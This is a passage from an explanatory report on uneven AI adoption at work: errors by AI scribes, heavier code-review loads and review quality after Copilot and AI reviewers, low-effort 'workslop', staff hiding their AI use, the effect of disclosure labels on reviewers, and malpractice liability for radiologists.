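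The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another, and 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data went into the record unchanged. If serious errors were equally common in those unchanged notes, about 60 of the 7,545 notes would have kept one because the doctor changed nothing. The true number could be lower, since doctors have less reason to edit a correct draft, or higher, since a doctor may fix the wording and still miss a wrong dose.

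*For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools, warns that fluent notes can contain omissions and invented statements serious enough to change a patient's treatment. All six scribes tested in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* left out information. *For the record* also reports that approval rates were highest for notes that clinicians drafted together with AI, although approval doesn't prove that a note is complete.

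At Davis, the doctors checked notes of their own visits, usually on the same day, so they could compare the draft with what they remembered. A colleague who reads the note a month later can't do that. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* warns that AI-generated text is often indistinguishable from an expert's. A label such as the one Stanford's emergency department used would show the colleague that AI had drafted the note, but not which sentence was wrong.

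Sometimes even the doctor who saw the patient can't catch an error in the note from memory. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two AI scribes in simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe repeated 11 of them in its notes and the other repeated 12. Ten of the 20 mistakes misrepresented what the patient said, and of those, one scribe repeated 8 and the other repeated all 10. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language understands only the interpreter's version, so checking the note against memory would seem to confirm the error. A colleague who speaks the language could catch it by asking the patient again.

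These errors can also weaken other checks. If a scribe omits a medicine and the next doctor uses the note to update the patient's medication list, the interaction software can't check new prescriptions against that medicine. No study described here planted known errors in AI-drafted notes and measured how often a later reader caught them before they affected care.

### When a workaround helps

Workarounds can reveal that a tool is failing. The barcode system required nurses to explain each override, which helped the hospitals see how often wristbands and batteries caused problems. One hospital group replaced the batteries in all its machines, and manufacturers changed hardware and software in response to some of Koppel and colleagues' findings. But when a nurse quietly scans a copied barcode, the hospital doesn't learn that something is wrong.

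Unapproved AI use can also show what staff need. Petersson and colleagues interpret it as a response to gaps in official systems and doubt that bans alone would end it. Yet a hospital can't learn from use that it doesn't know about. Rader and Brownstein (2026) worry in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility* that early adopters must test tools in isolation because hospitals and regulators move too slowly. One doctor may discover that a chatbot handles a certain drug badly while a colleague keeps relying on its answers. Some staff also have social reasons to hide their use.

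Records kept outside the system can protect patients. Nursing staff interviewed for *Inefficient Processes and Associated Factors in Primary Care Nursing* kept paper notes partly because the electronic record sometimes disconnected and lost data. Notes by a staff member who doesn't use the AI could also expose an error in a colleague's AI-drafted note, if someone compares the two.

Suppose the shared record leaves out 5% of a patient group's medicines and a separately compiled paper list leaves out 10%. If the omissions are independent, only 0.5% of medicines are missing from both. But 14% appear on only one list, and someone has to find out whether the patient is taking them. If nobody does, a doctor who reads only the paper list misses twice as many medicines as one who reads only the shared record.

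The benefit also depends on where the second list comes from. A handwritten copy of the electronic record repeats its omissions, but a list made by asking the patient or checking the medicines in their home can reveal a drug that hospital staff thought they had stopped.

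## What happens to reviewers when some colleagues produce much more with AI?

When some people produce much more with AI, their colleagues have more to review. Unless those colleagues get extra time or effective help, they must check each piece of work faster. Programmers widely report heavier review loads and shallower reviews, but many also say that AI has made their own reviewing better and faster. None of the studies described here compares teams with uneven adoption to teams with uniform adoption, or measures how many errors reviewers missed.

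### Why software has the best records

Programmers on a team usually can't change the shared version of their software directly. Each programmer edits a separate copy, saves the edits in steps called commits, and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge those commits into the shared version. A colleague reads the changes and approves them, asks for revisions or rejects them. Automated tests usually run as well, but code can pass them and still do the wrong thing.

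GitHub, a site where many projects keep their code, records who took each step in changing that code, and when. These records are public for open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. Researchers can see who wrote a change, who checked it, how long the review took and how much the author had to revise. Hospitals and offices rarely keep such detailed records of who checked whose work.

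The main gap in these records is that they don't reliably show AI use. Some AI agents open pull requests under their own names, but a programmer who pastes in a chatbot's code may leave no trace of it.

### After Copilot's preview in 2021

GitHub Copilot, one of the first widely used AI coding assistants, suggested code as a programmer typed. GitHub released a limited preview in June 2021 that officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript but not Java or C#. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) used this difference as a natural experiment in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*. They compared 1,660 Microsoft-owned open-source projects written mainly in supported languages with 1,095 written in others, from a year before the preview to a year after it.

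Relative to the comparison group, projects in supported languages added 17.7% more lines of code and received 4.3% more pull requests. For a given number of pull requests, contributors also made 2.4% more commits after submitting them. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the submitted code needed more correction.

They then divided 1,699 contributors into four groups by how many commits each had made before the preview, and called the most active quarter core contributors. The table gives the estimated changes for contributors in supported languages, calculated from the published coefficients.

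| Activity before the preview | Commits | Pull requests submitted | Pull requests reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +43.5% | +17.7% | +1.0% |
| Second quarter | +11.8% | +7.9% | +1.2% |
| Third quarter | −3.7% | +3.8% | −0.7% |
| Core contributors | −19% | +6.7% | +6.5% |

The 19% fall comes from a model of the logarithm of each person's monthly commits. The estimated change was 0.142 for other contributors, and the change for core contributors was 0.357 lower:

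$$0.142 - 0.357 = -0.215, \qquad e^{-0.215} - 1 \approx -0.19.$$

The article also reports that core contributors' commits fell by 42.9% relative to everyone else's, but that calculation omits a minus sign, and the correct figure is about 30%.

The rise in reviewing is much less certain than the fall in commits. Its p-value is 0.086, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a 0.9% decrease to a 14.4% increase. There is stronger evidence that core contributors reviewed work in about 5% more projects.

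Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot helped less experienced people produce more code, which experienced people had to review and fix. But they knew only which languages Copilot supported, not who used it. During the preview, access seems to have gone mainly to Microsoft and GitHub employees and to maintainers of popular projects. Core contributors may therefore have been more likely to have Copilot than the occasional contributors whose output rose.

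Some of the pattern could also have occurred without Copilot. People who were unusually busy in the year before the preview would probably have slowed down afterwards, and unusually quiet people would have become busier. The published equations don't separately account for changes among the busiest contributors in the comparison languages.

The extra reviewing also seems too small to explain the drop in commits. Core contributors had averaged 166 reviews a year, so a 6.5% increase is about 11 more reviews, or less than one a month. Xu and colleagues estimate that each core contributor made 164 fewer commits a year. Eleven reviews are unlikely to take as much time as 164 commits, and the number of pull requests core contributors submitted did not detectably fall. They may have bundled their work into fewer commits or moved to other tasks.

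AI now produces far more code than it did in 2021 and 2022. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) note in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* that AI generates 75% of new code at Google. Agents can also write entire pull requests, so reviewers may face much larger increases in work than they did then.

### A team of six

Suppose six people on a team each produce five items a week, such as pull requests or reports, and a colleague reviews each item. The team spends 15 hours a week reviewing 30 items, or 30 minutes per item. Two members then start using AI heavily and triple their output. The team now produces 50 items a week, and if it still has 15 hours for review, each item gets 18 minutes.

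If $N$ is the number of items, $f$ the share with a fault and $d$ the share of faults that reviewers detect, the number of faults that escape is

$$E = N f (1-d).$$

Suppose 10% of items are faulty, and reviewers detect 80% of faults when they spend 30 minutes per item but only 60% when they spend 18. If output grows by two-thirds, from 30 to 50 items a week, and review time falls from 30 to 18 minutes per item, missed faults more than triple, from 0.6 a week (30 × 0.1 × 0.2) to 2 a week (50 × 0.1 × 0.4). If reviewers still detected 80% of faults, they would miss one a week, so the shorter reviews account for most of the increase.

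The non-users also take on more of the reviewing. People can't review their own work, so most of the heavy users' extra items go to the other four. Everyone used to write five items a week and review five. If each item is equally likely to go to any of the author's five colleagues, each non-user now writes five and reviews nine, while each heavy user writes 15 and reviews seven.

Reviewers who hurry will also miss more faults in work produced without AI. The four non-users' 20 weekly items contain two faults. When reviewers caught 80% of faults, they missed an average of 0.4 of these a week, but now that they catch 60%, they miss 0.8. More faults would escape than before even if the heavy users' work were perfect.

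These numbers are invented. Whether a real team would do this badly depends on how much detection falls when reviewers have less time, and none of the studies measured that.

### What reviewers reported in 2026

Surveys suggest reviews have become more numerous and less thorough. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational software company where AI tools were widely available, and on 2,590 survey responses from others there. Among respondents who could compare their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22% found it easier. Overly large pull requests had become more common for 60% and less common for 13%.

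Among respondents, 47% also said they more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often. One interviewee had heard colleagues ask, "When do I do my own work?" About 9% of the people invited took part, and those struggling with reviews may have been more willing to answer.

Uneven adoption can also make it harder to decide how closely to check a colleague's work. Reviewers used to spend less time on code from authors with a good record. One interviewee now checks every pull request as closely as an intern's, because a reviewer can't tell how much attention the author paid to what the AI wrote. In addition, 49% of respondents said authors had been unable to explain a change more often, while 26% said this had happened less often.

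Interviewees complained that code authors repeated mistakes and ignored their comments, while survey respondents tended to say both problems had become less common. Newman and colleagues had recruited most interviewees from the company's busiest reviewers, so the burden may fall on a minority whose experience is hidden in the survey average. Some interviewees also worked on older code, which AI tools reportedly handled less well.

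*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, some recruited from projects known to receive AI-written pull requests. Since such pull requests became common, 77.8% had seen an increase in the number they had to review. Low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were at least a minor problem for 60.7% and a major one for 25.9%.

About 65% of these reviewers were more likely to postpone or skip an AI-written pull request if its description was vague, and 13% reviewed AI-written ones last. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work a reviewer must do when an author hasn't explained a change, tested it properly or taken responsibility for it.

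Respondents also trusted AI-written code less, even when it passed the automated tests. For a change meant to reorganise code without altering what it does, 52.3% would probably accept a human-written version without further explanation, compared with 19.7% for an AI-written one. The true effect of AI authorship is probably smaller than this gap, because the question about AI always came second and mentioned human explanation.

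This extra suspicion may be compatible with the shallower reviews reported in the other survey. Reviewers may scrutinise AI-written code more closely than they used to scrutinise a colleague's, but still give it less attention than they think it needs. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. If reviewers have more items to review and each takes longer, their workload rises for both reasons.

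In extreme cases, a project may stop accepting some contributions. Xu and colleagues describe how cURL, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, stopped offering rewards for security flaw reports in January 2026. AI-generated reports had taken up reviewers' attention without revealing useful problems.

### How a heavy load could weaken later reviews

Heavy loads may also make people worse reviewers over time. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) draws on a sample of 3,100 online articles and Reddit threads in which practitioners discussed code review. The researchers used AI to label the arguments, then built a theory with 26 factors and 67 relationships between them.

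In this theory, a heavier load makes reviews shallower because it leaves reviewers with less time and less motivation. Reviewers who only skim code learn less about it, so they are less able to judge the next change. People who review all day also write less code, which may weaken the skills they need for reviewing.

The theory is a set of hypotheses for others to test. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that online discussions over-represent early adopters and companies selling tools. But the Level Up survey supports the part about motivation, since 56% of respondents found reviewing more mentally draining than before and 24% disagreed.

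Colleagues may also learn less from each other. In the same survey, 62% agreed that reviews felt less like opportunities for mentoring, and some of Rahman's respondents had stopped writing long educational comments on what looked like unedited AI output. If reviewers also have less time for junior colleagues who write their own code, those colleagues could lose feedback because of other people's AI use.

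### Whether AI helps reviewers keep up

About 82% of reviewers in the Level Up survey had already used AI to cope with reviewing, most often to understand a pull request or to discuss and draft comments. Of those asked about its effects, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had worsened it. It had made reviewing faster for 68% and slower for 11%.

Yet people who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than people who didn't (r = 0.16, a small effect). AI may not have caused the difficulty, since heavy review loads may lead people to use AI. One interviewee had built a reviewing agent because reviews could otherwise have filled an eight-hour day.

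AI can also make each review faster without reducing the total time spent reviewing. In the team of six, suppose that AI cuts the time for a proper review by 30%, from 30 minutes to 21. Reviewing 50 items would still take 17.5 hours, more than the original 15. Everyone could then say both that AI had made reviewing faster and that it was harder to keep up. To keep the total within 15 hours, AI would have to cut the time per review by 40%.

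The reported improvement in quality is less certain, because people don't know which errors they missed. In the same survey, 54% said AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

Zhong and colleagues studied records of behaviour instead of opinions, covering 1.02 million pull requests in 207 open-source projects as the projects began using AI reviewers. The first AI reviewers were language models that commented on code, and later ones were agents that could also look up other files and run tools. The projects adopted these reviewers in three ways.

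| How projects adopted AI reviewers | Share of projects | Days to a decision per 1,000 changed lines, before AI reviewers | Change once agents took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 8.5 | −2.5 |
| Rapidly, starting with language models | 22% | 5.4 | No detectable change |
| Rapidly, once agents arrived | 32% | 10.4 | −4.5 |

Decisions therefore became faster in two of the three groups, but the researchers found no matching improvement in quality, which they judged by six warning signs, such as very large changes, missing explanations and dependence on the same reviewer. In projects that had rapidly adopted language models, the share of pull requests with at least one warning sign first rose by 8.0 percentage points and was still 4.4 points above its original level after agents arrived.

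That increase may be weak evidence of missed errors, because it came mostly from one warning sign, which applies when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. A project where one AI tool reviews every pull request will show this sign even if people review as carefully as before.

In the records, when an agent started the code review or several agents took part, a person often added just one short comment. In one case the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project accepted the change. That approval added little protection if the agent had misunderstood the bug.

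Researchers also disagree about whether people are checking AI-written code more or less over time. Agarwal and colleagues found that, in public GitHub projects, the share of accepted agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the share for human-written ones. But they cite another study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be right if more pull requests now get a human review but each review is less thorough.

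The answer also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who asked the agent to write it. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agent-written code appears to get more independent review than human-written code if researchers count that developer as an independent reviewer, but less if they count the developer as the author.

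### When AI-assisted review reverses the result

With an AI reviewer, the team of six could let through fewer faults than it did at the start, even at 50 items a week. The AI would have to catch most faults itself, or catch many while leaving people able to review well. In the table, the AI checks each item first and a person then looks for the remaining faults. The calculations assume that the two miss faults independently.

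| Situation | Faults caught by AI | Remaining faults caught by people | Escaped faults per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original team, 30 items | No AI review | 80% | 0.6 |
| 50 items, hurried reviews | No AI review | 60% | 2.0 |
| 50 items, 10 extra hours for review | No AI review | 80% | 1.0 |
| 50 items, moderately good AI | 50% | 60% | 1.0 |
| 50 items, better AI | 70% | 60% | 0.6 |
| 50 items, better AI that also saves reviewers time | 70% | 80% | 0.3 |
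| 50 items, better AI but less careful reviewers | 70% | 40% | 0.9 |

With hurried human reviews, the AI must catch 70% of faults to bring the number that escape back to 0.6. If it also summarises each item well enough for people to detect 80% of the remaining faults in 18 minutes, 0.3 escape. But if people relax because the AI has already checked the work, and catch only 40% of the remaining faults, 0.9 escape. That is fewer than with hurried reviews and no AI, but more than the original team let through.

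The benefit would also shrink if the AI and people tended to miss the same faults. If the AI catches 70% of faults and people catch 60%, a correlation of 0.2 between their misses raises the number of escaped faults from 0.6 to about 0.8.

False alarms take time too. If the AI raises two per item and a reviewer needs two minutes to dismiss each one, 14 of the 18 minutes remain for the rest of the review. In the Level Up survey, 28% of respondents said that AI feedback was difficult or time-consuming to verify at least half the time.

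AI could also help by preventing faults. With hurried reviews and no AI reviewer, the team would return to 0.6 escaped faults if the share of faulty items fell from 10% to 3%. As the earlier calculation showed, the heavy users could not achieve this alone, because reviewers would also be hurrying through the non-users' work. Either the non-users would have to make fewer mistakes too, or reviewers would have to spend more time on the riskier items.

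### Low-effort AI work in offices

Office workers often have to check a colleague's AI output even when nobody has asked them to review it. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees. In free-text answers about sharing AI-supported work, 63.6% said that senders should read and verify it first, and 18.9% described AI as moving work to the recipient. Because the answers were free-text, others may have experienced this problem without mentioning it.

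Recipients described checking claims, cutting unnecessary text and redoing work. One disliked colleagues who answered a question by pasting in an AI's reply, which the person asking could have got themselves. Another complained that some colleagues ran a generic AI review instead of reading the code, when the code's author could have run the same review.

Low-effort work can also make people wary of the sender. One employee who had received it would "be on guard for any future work from that person". Like the sceptical developer at TV 2, this employee might catch more mistakes, but would have less time for everyone else's work.

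Researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and at Stanford use the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but does little to advance the task. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports that 40% of 1,150 US desk workers had received some in the previous month. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* estimates that it makes up 15.4% of all work received and that each incident takes 1 hour and 56 minutes to deal with. Recipients decided what counted as workslop, so some of it may have been poor work that they wrongly attributed to AI.

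Most of that time may not be due to AI. In AB magazine's *Stop the workslop*, BetterUp researcher Alex Liebscher says employees spend about 20 minutes more on each instance of workslop than they would if the sender hadn't used AI. BetterUp puts the annual cost for a company of 10,000 people at $9 million. If only 20 of every 116 minutes are extra, AI would account for about $1.5 million of that, assuming colleagues would have sent as much poor work without it. BetterUp sells services to employers, so it has an interest in the larger figure.

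Estimates of how many people send such work also vary. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reports that 18% of people who used AI at work admitted sending AI-generated content that was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality. BetterUp later reported that 53% of employees send workslop at least some of the time. The questions may have differed, and "some of the time" could include a single occasion.

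Even 20 minutes per workslop item can matter when a few people produce much of the work. In the team of six, if 15.4% of the heavy users' 30 weekly items were workslop, their colleagues would spend about an hour and a half more each week dealing with it. That is a tenth of the team's 15 hours for review.

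## Who is accountable when only some of the team used AI?

The person who signs a piece of work usually answers for it, even if a colleague was better placed to catch the error or was the only one who knew AI had been used. Uneven adoption makes these situations more likely, because people who use AI have reasons to hide it from colleagues who don't. Telling reviewers about AI use gives them useful information, but the experiments described here do not show that a label alone makes them catch more errors, and under some conditions reviewers corrected errors less well. One experiment compares how users and non-users judge the same colleague, but none compares accountability in mixed and uniform teams.

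### One note, two doctors

In a hypothetical clinic, a trainee doctor uses an AI scribe for nearly every visit, while his supervising consultant uses it only for simple ones. A patient with an irregular heartbeat tells the trainee that she has stopped taking her blood thinner. The scribe leaves this out of its draft. The trainee is running late, so he changes a few words and sends the note to the consultant, who finds it clear and signs it. Nobody offers the patient another drug, and she later has a stroke.

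The consultant is accountable for the note because she signed it. The trainee could have caught the error most easily, because he heard what the patient said. The consultant would have had to ask the patient or go back to the recording, and nothing in the note gave her a reason to do so. The trainee also knew that AI had drafted the note. The consultant knew that he often used the scribe, but without a label she could not tell whether he had used it this time.

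If the hospital blamed only the consultant because she signed, it would do nothing about how the trainee checks his drafts. Blaming only the trainee, because he could have caught the error, would make her signature mean little. What each of them knew also matters because it affects what they could reasonably have checked. If the consultant had known about the scribe, she could have asked the trainee whether it had left anything out. But as a light user she had mostly seen it handle simple visits, so she might have trusted it anyway.

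### Why people hide their AI use

The trainee may have kept quiet because he expected the consultant to think less of him. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) concludes that using AI can make people more productive but carries a social penalty. Their poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), summarises three studies. Employees expected to seem lazier, less competent and less diligent if they got help from AI than from another source. Evaluators did judge AI users more harshly on all three traits than employees who had other help or none. In a hiring task with real incentives, participants who did not use AI were less likely to hire AI users.

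Reif told PsyPost that the research began with employees at several organisations who hesitated to use generative AI. They worried about how colleagues would react, not about the quality of its output.

Clinicians judge one another in a similar way. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins read about a doctor choosing a new drug for a patient with diabetes and rated the doctor's clinical skill from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.93 when the doctor used no generative AI, 4.99 when the doctor used it to verify a decision, and 3.79 when the doctor used it as the main decision aid.

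Using AI only as a check therefore removed more than half, but not all, of the penalty. Yet the same clinicians rated generative AI as moderately useful for making accurate assessments (4.30 out of 7). Only a small share of the roughly 4,000 people on the mailing list took part. They did so in August and September 2024, so opinions may have changed since.

The study of engineers is the most relevant to mixed teams because it separates users from non-users. For *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed 1,026 engineers identical Python code, telling only some of them that its author had used AI. On average, engineers rated the author's competence 9% lower when they believed AI had helped.

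*Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that average competence ratings fell from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale, while ratings of the code barely changed (7.02 and 6.90). Engineers who had not adopted AI lowered their competence ratings by 0.90 points, whereas adopters did not detectably lower theirs. Competence ratings fell by 0.83 points for women and 0.41 for men, and men who had not adopted AI lowered women's ratings by 1.79.

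People chose whether to adopt AI, so these results do not show that using it makes someone a more lenient judge. But if only non-users impose the penalty, its average size will shrink as adoption spreads. It would be 0.45 points if half of the reviewers were non-users, and 0.15 if one in six were. An AI user reviewed by a non-user would still face the full 0.90. People therefore have the most reason to hide AI use from non-users, who are also the colleagues least likely to know its usual faults.

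Fear of judgement also seems to affect who uses AI. Acar and colleagues asked 919 engineers whether their manager would think less of their coding ability for using it. Of those who expected almost no penalty, 61% used the AI tool, compared with 33% of those who expected a large one. However, average agreement was below 2 on a 7-point scale, so most engineers were not very worried. This fear probably explains only a small part of why so many engineers did not use the tool.

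More recent research suggests the penalty persists but depends on the workplace. In spring 2026, the software company Atlassian asked 961 US knowledge workers to rate a colleague who had written an email summarising a business proposal. Everyone saw the same email. Participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project if a note disclosed AI use. When the note said AI had saved the colleague time, 43% would recommend them, compared with 51% when it said AI had helped the team and the client.

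Participants who said their workplace celebrates AI use judged the colleague as barely lazier. Atlassian did not assign people to workplaces, so a celebratory culture may not be the cause. Such companies could employ more people who like AI.

The penalty may also make colleagues less helpful. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* (2026) reports that coworkers stigmatise colleagues who work with AI as dependent on it, and help them less. If reviewing counts as help, people who disclose their AI use may get less generous reviews. The developers at TV 2 also suggest this, since they avoided code they suspected an AI had written. Doctors have a further reason not to disclose their AI use. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (2026), 1,030 consumers rated doctors who advertised their AI use as less warm and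 competent than doctors who said they never used it, and were less willing to book an appointment with them.

### How common is concealment?

Estimates of how many people hide their AI use range from about a fifth to more than half. HRD's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work* describes a global survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG in which 57% of employees had avoided revealing their AI use or not been transparent about it. In the US results, reported by KPMG (2025), 50% had presented AI-generated content as their own and 58% had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy.

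In a survey of more than 1,000 US workers by the software company WalkMe, 48.8% said they hid their AI use to avoid judgement, including 53.4% of top executives (Fortune, 2025). TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* describes another survey, in which a third of AI users said they would avoid telling their managers. Some cited restrictive company policies or their colleagues' reactions. In Atlassian's 2026 survey of 1,006 US knowledge workers, nearly 80% said they were open about their AI use with managers and colleagues.

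These figures conflict less than they appear to. Someone who is usually open about using AI may still have hidden it once, and would be counted as concealing it in a survey that asks whether people have ever hidden their use. People may also exaggerate their openness. The most recent survey has the lowest figure, so concealment may be declining, but the questions and populations differ too much to establish a trend.

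None of the surveys measured whether work done with hidden AI use contained more errors, or whether the person who had to review it knew that AI had been used.

### Does it help a reviewer to know?

A reviewer who knows that AI drafted a piece of work can look for the kinds of mistakes AI tends to make. But an AI label can also change how much the reviewer trusts the work. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers.

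Each teacher saw one student's exercise with five answers, each clearly marked correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the grade came from either a human colleague or an AI system. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the proposed one was too harsh. For the rest, only one answer was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the proposed one was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grade.

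When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were an average of 1.38 points from the fair grade if the proposal was labeled as a human's and 1.58 points if it was labeled as an AI's, a difference of about 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, including their subject and county, the estimated gap was 0.30 points, or 22% (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50 points). When the proposed grade was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

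The teachers therefore did worse at correcting a harsh AI, though by less than a third of a point on a ten-point scale. The effect was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or considered themselves good with technology, but not among their older, less educated or less confident colleagues. But the differences between these groups are uncertain. Nearly half of the teachers used AI at least weekly to prepare lessons, but Goulas and colleagues didn't compare teachers by their own AI use, so the result for confidence with technology is only a hint that heavy users might defer more.

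Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let the harsh grade stand because they thought the AI was competent. This is doubtful, because they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the human's in both situations. The task was also unusually easy, since anyone could work out the fair grade by counting the correct answers. The experiment therefore measured willingness to overrule an AI more than the ability to spot its mistakes.

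A larger difference appeared in some companies when reviewers were told that an AI was their employee. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary paper from Boston University and the consulting firm BCG, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave managers in finance and human resources 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. The documents were the same in each case, but managers were told that they came from an AI tool the managers had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex.

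Across all 813 managers in the analysis, the stated source made no detectable difference to the quality of the review. Reviews were scored from 0 to 1, combining the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were correct. The average score was 0.48 for the AI tool and almost the same for the other stated sources. In the initial survey, 23% of managers worked in organisations that already listed AI agents on organisational or workflow charts. The table compares how managers from such organisations responded to the AI tool and the AI employee.

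| Managers whose organisations list AI agents on their charts | AI tool | AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| Review score (0 to 1) | 0.44 | about 0.37 |
| Asked for additional review | 50% | about 72% |
| Share of accountability they assigned to themselves | 51% | about 42% |
| Share of accountability they assigned to the AI | 19% | about 27% |

These managers reviewed less well and felt less responsible, but they also asked for more help, which could offset some of the harm. Suppose a manager catches half of all errors and asks a colleague to review half of the documents, where the colleague catches half of the remaining errors. Overall, 37.5% of errors are missed. If the manager catches only 43% of errors but asks the colleague to review 72% of the documents, 36.5% are missed. About as many errors get through, but the colleague has 44% more documents to review.

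The experiment is weaker evidence about disclosure than it first appears, because the managers knew that AI was involved in both columns of the table. The word "employee" also wasn't the only difference between the descriptions. Managers had only recently started using the tool themselves, whereas ALEX-3 had supposedly worked for them for six months. They may have felt like authors when using the tool and supervisors when working with ALEX-3, or assumed that ALEX-3 had proved reliable over those six months.

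BCG's public summary of *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) says that managers identified 18% fewer errors when the AI was framed as an employee, but it doesn't mention that the March draft found a decline only in organisations with AI agents on their charts. The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) does report that the stated source generally made little difference.

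A more informative label might work better. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found that 93% of people warned that the AI could be wrong later reported noticing errors in its results, compared with 81.6% of those not warned. But people who notice some errors can still miss others.

Some software projects are already trying disclosure rules. Rahman and colleagues cite a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, and about half of those 118 required contributors to disclose AI use. They also cite research in which projects with explicit policies had more disclosure and richer discussion during review. The policies may not have caused this difference, because projects that adopt them may already have more committed reviewers.

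Labelling AI use gives reviewers information but can make them less careful. Which effect matters more depends partly on how much time they have. Suppose the consultant receives 20 notes and can compare only 10 with the patients' records. AI drafted 10 of the 20 notes, and for simplicity all the serious errors are in those. Without labels, she checks half of the AI drafts on average. If she catches 80% of the errors in the notes she checks, she catches 40% of all the serious errors.

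With labels, she can check all 10 AI drafts. Even if the labels made her trust those notes more, so that she caught only 60% of their errors, she would do better than before. But if she had time to check all 20 notes, she would not need labels to choose among them, and the same extra trust would lower the share of errors she caught from 80% to 60%. Labels are therefore most useful to busy reviewers who use them to decide where to look. If the hand-written notes also contained errors, she would have to keep checking some of them.

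### Who gets the blame in court?

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that a doctor who uses AI faces more blame for missing something the AI found, but not for missing something the AI also missed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged hypothetical lawsuits, including one over a radiologist's failure to find bleeding in a patient's brain.

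When AI wasn't mentioned, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. Telling participants how reliable the AI was made them more sympathetic to the radiologist. Only a third sided with the patient when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding and participants knew how often the AI was wrong when it reported no bleeding.

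The same team later tested whether the order of work matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the 2026 experiment, in which 282 participants read about a radiologist who wrongly dismissed an AI's warning of a brain bleed. When the radiologist looked at the scan only once, with the AI's warning already visible, nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. When the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards, 53% thought so. Reading first without AI may therefore protect a radiologist legally even when it does not change the diagnosis.

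*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) found that AI advice can also protect doctors who follow it. Participants judged a doctor whose patient was harmed after receiving a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. They rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

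In a survey, 1,202 US adults rated a doctor's choice of dose about 0.4 points more reasonable when it followed the AI's advice than when it went against it. This held for both the standard dose (5.45 versus 5.03) and the nonstandard dose (5.16 versus 4.74). The 248 German physicians in another sample, who can serve as expert witnesses in court, also considered the nonstandard dose more reasonable when the AI had recommended it.

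These results suggest that users and non-users face different legal risks in a department where only some radiologists use AI. A user who disagrees with the AI and is wrong leaves a record that a patient's lawyer can use. A non-user leaves no such record, but if they make a mistake that the AI would also have made, they can't cite its agreement in their defense. Users therefore have a legal incentive to agree with the AI. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the radiology studies, worries that this will lead to unnecessary follow-up tests.

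Using AI could still reduce a radiologist's overall legal risk if it prevents enough errors. Suppose every missed bleed led to a lawsuit, and real jurors decided as the mock jurors did. A radiologist without AI who missed 100 bleeds would lose about 56 cases. One using AI who missed 75 would lose about the same number, even if the AI had flagged all 75. If AI prevented more than a quarter of a radiologist's misses, the radiologist would therefore lose fewer cases with it than without it.

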